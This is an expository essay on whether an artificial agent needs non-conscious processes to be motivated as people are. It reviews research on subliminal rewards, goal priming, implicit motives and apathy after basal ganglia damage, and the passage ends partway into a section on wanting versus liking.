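# Does an AI need a non-conscious part to be motivated as people are?

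## What is the question asking?

Motivation is whatever gets an agent to act and keeps it acting. Someone who is slightly hungry may notice the hunger and stay indoors, while someone hungrier leaves a warm house and walks several blocks for food. By contrast, a payroll program runs every month because a person started it or set a timer, and nothing inside it grows stronger as payday approaches. The example of walking for food comes from *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, by the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri. He thinks machines could have motivation without the feeling that goes with it in people.

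People are aware of some of the processes that motivate them but not others. They can usually say what they want, but often can't say why they want it so much today when they didn't last week. The question is whether an artificial agent needs a similar mixture, or whether explicit goals and rules alone could keep it motivated. The question comes in roughly this form from AURELIS's *Can Motivation be Purely Conscious?* (2021), a short essay that calls purely conscious motivation a chimera. It is difficult largely because "motivated", "non-conscious" and "as people are" can each mean several things.

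### What motivation does

Psychologists disagree about how to define motivation, and a few have doubted that the concept is useful. When comparing people and machines, it is safest to define motivation by its functions, because this leaves open what carries them out. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the process that initiates, guides and maintains goal-oriented behaviour, and adds that it explains why individuals disengage when interest or value declines.

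The psychologist Andrew Elliot (2023), in *Energization and Direction Are Both Essential Parts of Motivation*, reduces the list to two items, energisation and direction. Energisation, the "why" of behaviour, is a desire, interest, fear or concern of a certain strength. Direction, the "how", is the specific possibility that the person goes after. For example, a student sees classmates studying for an exam and feels a desire to achieve (energisation), then adopts the goal of beating them on the exam (direction). Energy without direction tends to produce aimless activity. Clinical research on apathy uses much the same division. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* separates the directional side of motivated behaviour, towards or away from something, from an "activational" side seen in vigour and persistence.

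Energising is the hardest of these jobs to carry over to a machine, because a processor runs at much the same speed whether or not the task matters. The nearest equivalents are probably how much computation a system spends on a task, how many times it retries after a failure, and how large a penalty it will accept before it switches to something else.

The ability to give up also belongs on the list of what motivation involves. When people run into obstacles, they may persist, or they may modify, reprioritise or abandon the goal. *A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment* points to a growing body of research on the value of adjusting when a goal has become unattainable or too costly. In *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a set of slides on Clarion, a computer model of the mind, Wilson, Helie and Sun say that an agent's actions must be consistent and persistent,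 but that the agent must also be able to drop an activity when necessary. A hungry person who keeps waiting outside a closed shop is not better motivated than one who goes home. Motivation is therefore whatever starts, directs, energises and sustains an agent's behaviour, and lets it give up when it should.

An *explicit goal* is a represented end state that the system can inspect, state and reason about, such as "Buy bread at the corner shop." *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) bases its account on the principle that a goal contains a representation of the desired outcome, and so ends once that outcome is reached.

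A *drive* is a standing tendency whose strength varies with need and opportunity, and which favours some goals over others. Hunger, for example, subsides and comes back. *A meta-theoretical framework for organizing and integrating theory and research on motivation* quotes a passage about how animals want food, safety and sex, but not all the time. A drive does not have to serve the body. *A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel's Principles* recounts that the 1985 edition of that neuroscience textbook counted curiosity as a drive, although curiosity corrects no bodily imbalance.

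Wilson and colleagues contrast drives with goals. Several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time. Drives are diffuse and more or less hard-wired, whereas goals are specific and the agent forms them flexibly. They also hold that the process that generates drives is "not readily accessible cognitively". This is a claim about people (and about Clarion, which imitates people). It doesn't follow from the idea of a drive, since a program could store its hunger as a number and print it on request.

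Elliot relates goals to energisation with a formula: *[specific goal] in order to [energisation]*. One student tries to master the course material in order to develop her skills. Another has the same goal because she fears failing and being rejected by her family. Elliot once assumed that energisation starts the pursuit of a goal and then plays no further part. He now thinks it stays connected to the goal and affects the pursuit throughout. If he is right about people, the formula also helps to state the question about machines. Anyone can give a program a specific goal, but it is much less clear whether the program also needs something to fill the energisation half of the formula.

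### Three senses of "non-conscious"

A process is *unfelt* if there is no experience of it, as is presumably true of the kidneys regulating salt. A process is *unreportable* if the system cannot state it or reason with it, as when native speakers follow a grammar rule they could not put into words. A process is *non-symbolic* if it works through graded or learned quantities rather than explicit statements and rules. Balancing on a bicycle is a fair example, because the corrections vary by degrees and no sentence in the rider's head specifies them.

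In people, these properties overlap enough that one word often covers them all. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun (2024) divides mental processes into explicit ones, "roughly, conscious, deliberative", and implicit ones, roughly unconscious and intuitive. In Clarion, his own model, symbols and rules carry out the explicit processes and neural networks carry out the implicit ones, so the division sorts processes by both awareness and form of representation. Sun hedges the division ("roughly", "relatively easily accessible"), and it may be adequate as a first approximation to the human mind, but it soon fails as a way of sorting machines.

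A chess engine gives each position a numerical score, searches through possible moves and replies, and plays the move that leads to the best score it finds. The score directs everything the engine does. In older versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, experts wrote the scoring formula by hand using chess concepts and then tuned it by testing, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. A programmer could read what the formula rewarded, so the process was explicit to its programmer. It was also symbolic in the sense that matters here, because written rules produced the score, even though the score itself was a number.

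The engine itself can output the score. By the current Stockfish convention, an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and the Stockfish documentation describes an option that displays the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. But the engine cannot give reasons for the score, discuss those reasons, or conclude that it has been overvaluing its bishops. In that sense it cannot report its evaluation, even though the people who wrote the evaluation could understand it. Presumably the engine does not feel the evaluation either, though that rests on a general assumption about chess programs rather than on a test.

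Stockfish's developers later added a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, and in 2024 Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted formula. Anyone can still read the score, but no one can now find the reasons for it in a list of chess concepts. The evaluation went from symbolic to non-symbolic, but the engine still could not report it and presumably still did not feel it. The question of whether the engine's guiding process is "conscious" or "non-conscious" therefore has no definite meaning unless the asker says which sense is intended.

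### Three readings of "as people are"

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charging dock when its battery runs low might resemble a hungry person in three ways. The first is its *behaviour*, since it stops cleaning, makes its way round obstacles to the dock, and resumes afterwards. The second is its *internal organisation*, if a need for charge builds up gradually inside it and competes with other tendencies. A single line of code that sends it back at 15% charge would produce similar trips without that organisation. The third is its *experience*, if running low is unpleasant for it.

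Each reading calls for different evidence. Anyone can check behaviour from outside, at least in principle. Comparing organisation requires looking at the mechanism. There is no agreed test for experience, and behaviour alone will not settle the matter, since the dispute is over whether something could behave this way and feel nothing.

Nahum and colleagues explicitly take the behavioural reading. They study language models' self-reports of motivation and their subsequent behaviour, and warn that these reports do not imply any subjective experience. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly focuses more on how motivation is organised. He describes a goal in the brain as several interacting parts: a representation of the outcome, a plan for reaching it, and an estimate of whether it is worth the effort. Different regions of the frontal cortex maintain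 these parts, and they have to settle on a compatible combination before a person commits to a goal.

Readers can easily confuse one reading with another. O'Reilly writes that computer models need to "experience something like frustration" when something blocks their progress. He could mean a signal that has the same effects as frustration, or frustration that the model feels. The surrounding discussion is about how a model should monitor its own progress, which suggests he means the signal, a much weaker claim than that the model feels frustration.

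### Why machines change the question

People have a non-conscious part of motivation in addition to a conscious one. O'Reilly argues that people should typically be aware of their active goals, because the brain states that hold those goals are so central and influential, but that they need not be aware of the forces that activated the goals. It therefore makes sense to ask what the non-conscious part contributes. Researchers can compare what people say about their motives with what moves them.

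Whether any existing AI system has conscious experience is disputed. If none does, every part of such a system is non-conscious, so it already has a non-conscious part, however it was designed. The question about feeling then becomes whether the system lacks something because no part of it is conscious.

The other two senses hold up better because they raise questions about design, which we can investigate without first having a theory of consciousness. The first is whether an agent could run entirely on goals and reasons that it can state. The second is whether explicit rules could motivate an agent without graded or learned quantities underneath.

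Sun argued in January 2024 that language models correspond roughly to human intuition and instinct, which he places on the implicit side of the mind, and that they lacked a full explicit side. His view of what the models could not do is now dated, but his claim that they were also short of intrinsic motives is still interesting. On his account, these systems consisted almost wholly of the kind of processing that is non-conscious in people, yet they were missing the part that motivates. So a non-conscious part and a motivating part need not be the same thing.

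### The kinds of machine at issue

*Rule-based systems* act by matching explicit rules to explicit descriptions of the situation. A rule has the form "if this holds, do that", and the current goal is often part of the condition. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* describes how ACT-R, a long-established program for modelling human thought, holds the goal in a dedicated slot that particular rules load and update. The slides by Wilson and colleagues give working examples. In one rule, in effect, if the goal is ordinary inference, the program takes one more step of inference. In another, if the program has a lot of information about a subject and still cannot reach the proposed conclusion, it answers no. People reason like this when they decide that a famous politician can't be six foot six because they would have heard. A programmer can read every such rule, and can have the system display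 the ones it has just used.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward (a number that rates the outcome), and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. It usually learns a large set of numerical values or connection strengths, so the result is non-symbolic. O'Reilly observes that these models typically have one overriding goal, to accrue as much reward as possible, and contrasts this with the variety of things that people want. Wilson and colleagues point out that the world only changes into a new state, so something has to turn that state into a reward.

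*Language models* are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and give useful answers. A model on its own writes a reply, one word or fragment at a time, and stops. A *language-model agent* is a model run repeatedly, with tools and memory, to carry out a task. An ordinary program, the *outer loop*, calls the model again after each step.

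Language models fit the three senses awkwardly. Their processing is non-symbolic because it uses learned numbers, but their output is sentences, which can state goals. A stated goal may not describe what actually produces the behaviour. Nahum and colleagues remark that, although these models are built for language, it is not obvious that they can use it to describe their own motivational state.

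## How much of human motivation works without awareness?

To study what people leave out when they describe their own motives, psychologists have hidden rewards, such as coins, and measured whether people still worked harder for larger rewards. They have also slipped words about achievement into unrelated puzzles, and compared what people say they want with the stories they make up. Nearly all of this research uses "non-conscious" to mean unreportable. An experimenter can check whether someone can name a coin, but it is much harder to check that the person had no experience of it, so we learn less from the results about what is unfelt.

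### Squeezing harder for an unseen coin

In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione et al., 2007), 18 people lay in a brain scanner and squeezed a hand grip for money. Each trial began with a picture of a pound or penny coin, shown for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds between two "mask" images that made it hard to see. Then a drawing of a thermometer appeared, and its fluid rose as the person squeezed. The higher the fluid rose, the more of the coin the person expected to keep. Over 270 trials each, people squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations.

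To test awareness, the team showed participants the same masked coins again and asked them to answer "seen pound", "seen penny", "guess pound" or "guess penny". People said they saw nearly all the coins at 100 milliseconds and almost none at 17 or 50. Nobody guessed better than chance at 17 milliseconds, but twelve of the 18 did at 50, so they were picking up something about coins that they mostly said they had not seen. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only the cases in which people guessed at chance, and still found a stronger grip for pounds.

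This test is fairly good but not perfect. Each person made 60 guesses at each duration, and by the usual statistical threshold someone could get 37 right (62%) and still count as guessing. A few participants may therefore have seen slightly more than the test detected. But the average across all the chance-level cases was 51% correct, so there was probably little undetected seeing.

The effect was small. The paper shows it in graphs and gives no single figure for its size, but in Scitizen's *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007), an account for general readers, the team wrote that people "only squeezed a little harder" for the larger unseen amounts. Dobbs and Persaud also describe the effect as very small in *Unknown desires, the pallidum, and Parkinson's*. Hidden coins pushed people in the same direction as visible ones, but much less. The team thought the result gave no support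 to subliminal advertising, or to Freud's idea that unconscious motives push people towards things they consciously reject.

When the coins were visible, only one brain region responded reliably more to pounds than to pennies. It lies deep in the front of the brain and includes the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from circuits that respond to reward. The region also distinguished pounds from pennies when the coins were shown for 50 milliseconds, but not when they were shown for 17. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, followed the same pattern in the 12 people from whom the team could record it. So grip force is the only evidence for unconscious motivation at 17 milliseconds, where the awareness test is most convincing.

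The participants knew from the written instructions that squeezing harder would win them more money, and they could have stated that goal at any point. But they could not report how much was at stake on a particular trial. In Elliot's terms, the hidden coins affected energisation but not direction.

Other experiments have found similar effects on effort. In *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements*, larger rewards made people move their eyes more often even when they could not see the reward cue, although visible cues had a stronger effect. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. This is closer to motivation in the unfelt sense than the coin experiments are, but the evidence still depends on people's reports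 of what they felt.

### What seeing the reward adds

A reward is worth effort only if there is some chance of getting it. In standard theories of motivation, effort therefore depends on both the reward's value and its attainability. In the simplest version, a person multiplies the two, so neither fifty cents nor one cent is worth any effort when there is no chance of winning it.

Zedelius, Veling and Aarts (2012), in *When unconscious rewards boost cognitive task performance inefficiently*, tested whether people can still combine information about a reward's value and whether they can win it when they can't see the reward. They asked 41 students to remember lists of five short words through a few seconds of distraction. Before each list, the students read whether they could win a coin on that trial. Then a masked coin of 1 or 50 cents appeared for 17 or 300 milliseconds.

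With clearly visible coins, students did best when they could win 50 cents, and a 50-cent coin they could not win made no comparable difference. When the coins were shown only briefly, a 50-cent coin improved memory on trials where students had just been told they could not win it. The hidden coin apparently made them try harder anyway.

In a second experiment, with 33 students, the researchers told each person at the start either that the rewards were always attainable or that they never were. Briefly shown coins now had the same effects as visible ones. Higher value helped the students who could win and made no difference to the others. Presumably the students could decide once whether the coins were worth any effort, and didn't have to combine value with attainability on each trial.

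These results are suggestive but not strong. Each student in the first experiment did only seven trials of each kind. The researchers had also predicted that briefly shown 50-cent coins would help on winnable trials, but the coins did not help. Zedelius and colleagues suggest that the chance of winning anything had already pushed effort to its limit. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data. They tested the visibility of the briefly shown coins with 25 other people, who identified 51% of them correctly.

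Most comparisons of this kind have another problem. Goldstein and Hassin (2017) point out in *Definitely maybe* that researchers for many years confused the effects of consciousness with the effects of how long a stimulus lasts. A coin shown for 300 milliseconds is easier to see than one shown for 17, but it also gives the brain a stronger signal. The stronger signal might produce both the awareness and the better use of effort, without the awareness affecting the effort.

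If the finding holds up, awareness mostly adds the ability to hold back effort. A hidden reward can make people try harder, but they cannot weigh it against other information and conclude that the effort is pointless. Hidden rewards may have other limits too. In *Task Difficulty Regulates How Conscious and Unconscious Monetary Rewards Boost the Performance*, people had to compare each item in a sequence with an earlier one. Hidden high rewards improved accuracy when people compared an item with the one just before it, but not with the one two back. Visible rewards improved accuracy in both cases.

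Seeing a reward doesn't always help. Zedelius and colleagues cite earlier work in which a high reward shown midway through a memory task harmed performance if people saw it, probably by distracting them, but not if they didn't see it.

In people, awareness seems to combine a goal's value with its attainability. An artificial agent also needs some way to combine the two if it is to avoid wasting effort, but a program can multiply two numbers without being aware of either, and nothing in these experiments implies that the agent needs to feel anything to do this.

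### Learning from cues that people do not see

People who squeeze harder for a pound are drawing on years of handling money. A harder test is whether they can learn what to do from unfamiliar cues that they never consciously see. Psychologists call this kind of learning, about which actions bring reward and which bring punishment, *instrumental conditioning*.

Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* that people learned to respond to symbols that predicted a win and to hold back from symbols that predicted a loss, even though the symbols were masked from awareness. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) also found the effect in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, but only when people attended to the place where the hidden symbol appeared.

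More recent experiments have not supported the idea. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2020) ran a more sensitive version of the 2008 task, then another version that hid the symbols differently, shortened the delay before the outcome, and replaced money with a reward that satisfies an appetite. Both experiments produced evidence that people had learned nothing. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) then ran a registered replication of the original study, committing to their plan in advance. FORRT, an open-science group, lists the replication as failed in its replication atlas entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

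Perhaps people need awareness to learn what a cue means but not to act on it later, much as a driver has to think about the pedals at first but not with practice. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) tested this in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*. People saw symbols and either pressed a key or held back. Pressing won a token for one symbol and lost one for the other. In one condition, the symbols were in plain view for the first 70 trials, while people learned, and masked for the next 70. In the other, they were masked throughout.

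The researchers measured success with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when responses to the two symbols don't differ and rises as people tell them apart. It averaged 2.90 with visible symbols, which is very good, and 0.03 with masked ones. When people learned with visible symbols that were then masked, it fell to −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by roughly 17 to 1 for learning under masks, and 12 to 1 for using earlier learning under masks.

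After every masked trial, participants judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. The researchers threw out each trial on which someone was both confident and right, and dropped 12 of the 38 participants for having too many such trials. This makes it unlikely that the remaining people saw the symbols, but it leaves a fairly small sample of 26. The method could also discard some trials on which people guessed correctly by luck.

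Habits looked like the best remaining candidate for motivation without awareness, since people often describe them as automatic. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) had people practise accepting some symbols and rejecting others for 400 trials to collect ice creams, then changed which ice creams were worth having. When the symbols were visible, the 75 people in the final analysis made more mistakes if the right answer went against their habit, as expected. When the symbols were masked to keep them out of awareness, people neither chose correctly nor fell back on the habit.

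Most of these failures come from overlapping teams, though Skora and colleagues cite one from a different laboratory. They also mention one contrary result, in which people responded faster to hidden symbols that predicted reward, even though their choices were no better. That experiment hid the symbols differently and didn't check awareness on each trial. Simpler learning, such as associating two stimuli, may well work without awareness.

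The failures do not overturn the coin experiment. The coins changed how strongly people performed an action they were about to perform anyway, whereas the symbols had to affect which of two actions they chose. Familiarity may also matter, since people have handled coins for years, but 400 trials of practice did not make the ice-cream symbols effective. A hidden cue can probably raise or lower effort slightly but cannot determine which action a person takes.

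### Goal priming and its troubles

The psychologist John Bargh made a much stronger claim, that ordinary surroundings can start people pursuing a goal without their knowing it. In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) used a procedure called *goal priming*. They gave people a word puzzle containing words such as "strive" and "attain", then a demanding and seemingly unrelated task. People who had seen the achievement words did better than those who had seen neutral words. In another experiment, more of the people who had seen achievement words kept working after a signal to stop.

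People in these experiments usually see the words clearly, but they are assumed not to notice how the words affect their later behaviour. Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, accepted the findings as reported and treated them as evidence that a goal can both start and guide behaviour without conscious awareness.

The same year, Harris, Coburn and colleagues published *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*. They repeated Bargh's procedure with 98 people and found no benefit; the primed group did slightly worse on average. They then tested 66 people with a five-minute delay, which should have strengthened the effect according to the original paper, and again found no benefit.

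Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, a meta-analysis of 133 studies that used words as primes. The average effect was about 0.35 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had seen the prime would show more of the behaviour than one who hadn't about 60% of the time. The effect was larger when people valued the goal, which suggests that the words did more than bring actions to mind. It did not depend on how easily people expected to reach the goal. Dai and colleagues found a similar average effect in a larger meta-analysis in 2023.

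The failed replications and the meta-analysis conflict less than they seem to. If the true effect is 0.35, a study of 98 people would miss it more often than not, so the failed replications are good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. The meta-analysis will overestimate the effect if researchers tended to publish the experiments that worked, and statistical corrections for this are imperfect. Large studies with plans fixed in advance would do more to settle the question than another meta-analysis.

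Even a reliable priming effect would not show that people were unaware of it. The main complaint of Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) in *Unconscious influences on decision making* was that researchers had repeatedly concluded from poor tests that people were unaware. An experimenter who waits until the end and asks a vague question may be measuring what participants remember or think worth mentioning. A good test has to be given soon enough, cover the information that drove the behaviour, and be sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. When Newell and Shanks applied standards like these, they found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions.

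Some experiments do hide the words. *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion* (Takarada and Nozaki, 2018) reports that people gripped faster and harder when barely visible words about effort were followed by visible pleasant words. In *Unconscious goal pursuit strengthens voluntary force during sustained maximal effort* (Takarada and Nozaki, 2024), 17 students squeezed as hard as they could for about four minutes, and produced more force when hidden words such as "to strive" came just before visible words such as "fantastic". The sample is small, and the researchers used a separate group of people to test whether the hidden words were visible. As with the coins, the students had already been told to squeeze, so the hidden words affected at most how hard they did it.

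Julie Huang and Bargh gave the boldest version of the theory in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). They argue that an active goal directs a person's attention and behaviour towards achieving that goal, whether or not the person is conscious of it, and sometimes against the person's wider interests. They call goals "selfish" in much the same sense as biologists do genes.

Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous "unconscious" goals that drive behavior?*, replied that goals form a hierarchy, in which broad conscious goals activate narrower ones. Participants in a priming experiment have agreed to take part and are trying to do the task, so a prime might affect a narrower goal that serves that aim, but it would not start anything on its own. Srinivasan also doubted that anyone had rigorously shown that the primed goals were unconscious.

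Ran Hassin made the most general defence in a 2013 paper, *Yes It Can*. He argued that conscious processing has such limited capacity that unconscious processes can probably carry out every basic high-level function that conscious ones can, including pursuing goals. When critics questioned the evidence, Goldstein and Hassin granted that some of the findings, including some of their own, were now in doubt. They maintained that the doubts applied to a small part of a large literature and that new supporting results kept appearing. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that unconscious goal pursuit is impossible, but a large number of results adds little support if many of them depend on the same weak tests of awareness.

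### Motives that questionnaires miss

A separate line of research studies lasting differences between people, without using hidden stimuli. *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?* (David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger, 1989) argued that people have two sets of motives, which psychologists measure differently. They measure *explicit* motives by asking people in a questionnaire how ambitious or sociable they are. To measure *implicit* motives, they show people ambiguous pictures and ask them to make up a story about each one. Trained coders then count how often the stories mention doing something well (achievement), being close to others (affiliation) or having influence over them (power).

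The motives people report are only weakly related to the motives scored from their stories. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) pooled the available studies and found an average correlation of about 0.13, so knowing how ambitious someone claims to be barely helps predict how much achievement appears in their stories. If both methods measured the same thing, the correlation should be much higher.

McClelland and colleagues held that implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, when they are drawn to the activity itself. They held that explicit motives predict deliberate choices and immediate responses to a particular situation, especially when others make their expectations clear. On this view, a man who describes himself as ambitious but rarely writes about achievement in his stories will probably sign up for an advanced course, because that choice fits how he sees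 himself. Whether he still works at the exercises months later, when nobody is checking, depends more on his implicit motive.

Implicit motives work much like drives, and people may never have put theirs into words. If the theory is right, a stated goal can direct someone's behaviour for a while without supplying the energy to keep it up.

The low correlation between the story and questionnaire measures is weaker evidence for two kinds of motive than it seems. The measures differ in format, and scores from a handful of stories vary a lot by chance, both of which would lower the correlation even if there were only one kind of motive. The difference in what the two measures predict is better evidence, because noise alone would not produce it. A mismatch between the measures also does not show that people *cannot* report their implicit motives, since a questionnaire may ask the wrong thing,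 or people may describe the person they would like to be. People do not report these motives, and perhaps cannot, but they may still feel them, since someone can enjoy every difficult problem they work on without concluding that achievement matters to them.

### Setting effort and pursuing goals

The case for non-conscious motivation doesn't depend on the experiments with hidden coins and primed words, which have drawn most of the argument. Goldstein and Hassin distinguish stimuli that people do not perceive from processes that people do not notice, and the second category is much larger. For example, on trials where Pessiglione's participants saw the pound coin clearly, they could report the coin, the rule and their intention to squeeze. But presumably none of them could have said how seeing the coin led them to squeeze with that particular amount of force, or why they squeezed slightly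 less hard than ten trials earlier.

People also misjudge what has influenced them when the influences are in plain sight. Masicampo and Baumeister describe work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explaining their behaviour overlooked factors that had clearly affected it, and denied the influence when asked about it directly. In a later experiment, researchers used sleight of hand to swap people's choices for different ones. Most people didn't notice and readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. A critic in the tradition of Newell and Shanks could answer that a bad explanation afterwards doesn't prove a lack of awareness at the time. This objection is fair for some of these studies but seems unlikely to explain all of them.

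So there is good evidence that the processes that set people's effort are largely unreportable. They are probably also non-symbolic, since force rose gradually as the coins stayed on the screen for longer, while reports of seeing them jumped from almost none to almost all. It is unclear whether they are also unfelt, because someone may feel keen or tired without knowing what caused the feeling.

Researchers dispute whether people can take up a complex goal, pursue it through obstacles and revise it wholly without awareness. The experiments that seem to show they can have mostly involved people who had already agreed to a task and knew what it was. When researchers tested awareness most strictly, hidden cues failed to guide even a choice between pressing a key and not pressing it. Masicampo and Baumeister, who are generally sympathetic to unconscious control, still attribute making plans,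 imagining outcomes and comparing alternatives to conscious thought. They cite experiments in which changing what people consciously thought about changed what they later did. On that evidence, human motivation seems to combine conscious and unconscious processes, since people can usually state their goal but can seldom explain how much effort they give it.

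## Does feeling move people to act?

Someone who walks to the shop for bread will probably say they went because they felt hungry. Suri calls this the intuitive theory of motivation, in which a bodily need produces a conscious feeling, and the feeling produces an action of suitable kind and strength. If the theory is right, a machine that feels nothing lacks what moves people to act, but if it is wrong, feeling may be only a by-product of motivation.

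"Non-conscious" here means unfelt. The ideal experiment would remove a person's feelings, leave everything else in place, and see whether the person still acted. No one knows how to do that, but after certain rare brain injuries, people can still understand, talk and move, yet do almost nothing unless prompted.

### People who act only when prompted

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three people who became profoundly inactive after a toxic illness of the brain. They had normal intelligence and little or no trouble moving, and the inactivity lifted when somebody stimulated them. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These structures, deep beneath the cortex, help to select and start actions.

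In a later review, *Auto-Activation Deficit*, Laplane and Dubois (2001) define the condition as a failure of spontaneous mental activity. It can affect behaviour, thought or emotion, and outside stimulation can completely reverse it. Patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. Baars (2002) retells some of the cases in *Empty mind*. A businessman whose brain damage followed a wasp sting did almost nothing all day, but could play high-level bridge once someone prompted him. Another man spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move.

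The neurologist Michel Habib (2004) describes one patient in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* ("athymhormia" is another name for the condition). He was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and still had energy for gardening, reading and fine food. Then several tiny strokes damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain, and within weeks he lost interest in nearly everything. Over the next seven years he could still do some teaching, as a routine. He went to board meetings but never spoke on his own initiative. At the clinic he would sit silent and motionless until the neurologist asked a question, which he usually answered briefly and well. If the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always replied that he had not been thinking of anything.

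The professor still had explicit goals. He forced himself to get up in the morning, ate "by principle" because he had no appetite, and said, "I do things just because I ought to." So a person who feels no enthusiasm can still act on principle, but the professor mostly followed old routines this way and did not begin anything. Habib found no sign of depression, and the professor's memory and general intelligence were normal. But he failed badly at a card-sorting test that requires people to work out a hidden rule, so the strokes had affected more than his motivation.

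What such patients feel is less clear. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* reports that they feel hunger and pain but lack the will to react. It describes an 18-year-old woman on a beach who felt the heat of the sun but stayed where she was until she had second-degree burns. If that is accurate, even strong discomfort is not always enough to make a person move. But the professor said he had no appetite. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than a day without any, and seemed as satisfied eating dishes he had once disliked as eating his favourites. We can't infer much from the lack of complaints, because someone who never starts a conversation won't mention his hunger whether he feels it or not.

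An empty mind can't be the whole explanation for the inactivity. In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) found complete mental emptiness in only six of 13 patients and partial emptiness in one. The other six presumably had thoughts and still did little about them. Some patients also reported dreams, so the injury had not ended their experience.

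### Force for money and force on request

Case reports can't easily show whether a patient doesn't care about a reward or cares but does nothing about it. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tried to tell the two apart with the kind of hand grip Pessiglione had used in the hidden-coin experiment. They compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. People with Parkinson's lack dopamine, a chemical messenger, in part of the basal ganglia, and are often apathetic too.

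Each person did two tasks. In the first, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the second, the amount of money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also recorded skin conductance as a sign of how the patients evaluated the money.

The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums of money, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. The two groups did not differ in how they followed the instructions or in how their skin responded to the money.

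Both tasks used the same movement, so weakness cannot explain the result. Someone else set the force in the first task, but in the second the patients had to decide for themselves how much effort to make for a sum of money, which they could no longer do. Understanding an instruction and registering a reward are therefore not enough for self-driven effort, at least in people. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of possible rewards.

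Skin conductance does not measure feeling, so this result doesn't show that the patients felt the value of the money and still didn't act. In Pessiglione's experiment, skin conductance responded even to coins that people mostly said they had not seen. The patients were also conscious throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether the missing step is felt. With 13 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference in the skin responses.

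In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (2013), Adam, Leff and colleagues found a similar indifference to reward in one patient, KD, and partly reversed it. KD was a sociable 41-year-old until strokes damaged both sides of his globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. He lost his job and then did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered".

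In one test, KD had to look quickly at a target on the left or right, and only one side paid money. Healthy men started moving their eyes about 13 milliseconds sooner when the target was on the paying side. KD's average starting times for the two sides differed by one millisecond. In another test, a traffic light turned from red to amber to green, and people won most if their eyes moved almost the instant it turned green. To move that soon, they had to commit before seeing green and risk a ten-pence fine. The healthy men made 42% of their movements early enough to suggest that they were taking this gamble. KD made 8% of his that early, and he was fined for most of those.

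An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, KD began to gamble too. He moved early in 14% of the first hundred trials and 43% of the last hundred. Six healthy men who repeated the test without the drug showed no such change, so practice probably does not explain the increase. Longer treatment with a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors worked even better, and KD became more motivated and sociable.

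Dopamine drugs don't help everyone with the condition. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, describe LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide who became inert after a heroin overdose deprived his brain of oxygen. His doctors raised his levodopa to 750 milligrams a day and saw no change. His brain damage was in a somewhat different place from the other man's, which may be why the drug didn't help him.

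### Wanting and liking

KD's recovery fits the distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long drawn between *wanting* something (being drawn to pursue it) and *liking* it (enjoying it once obtained). The two usually go together, but Berridge has found evidence that they depend on partly different brain processes and that dopamine matters much more for wanting.

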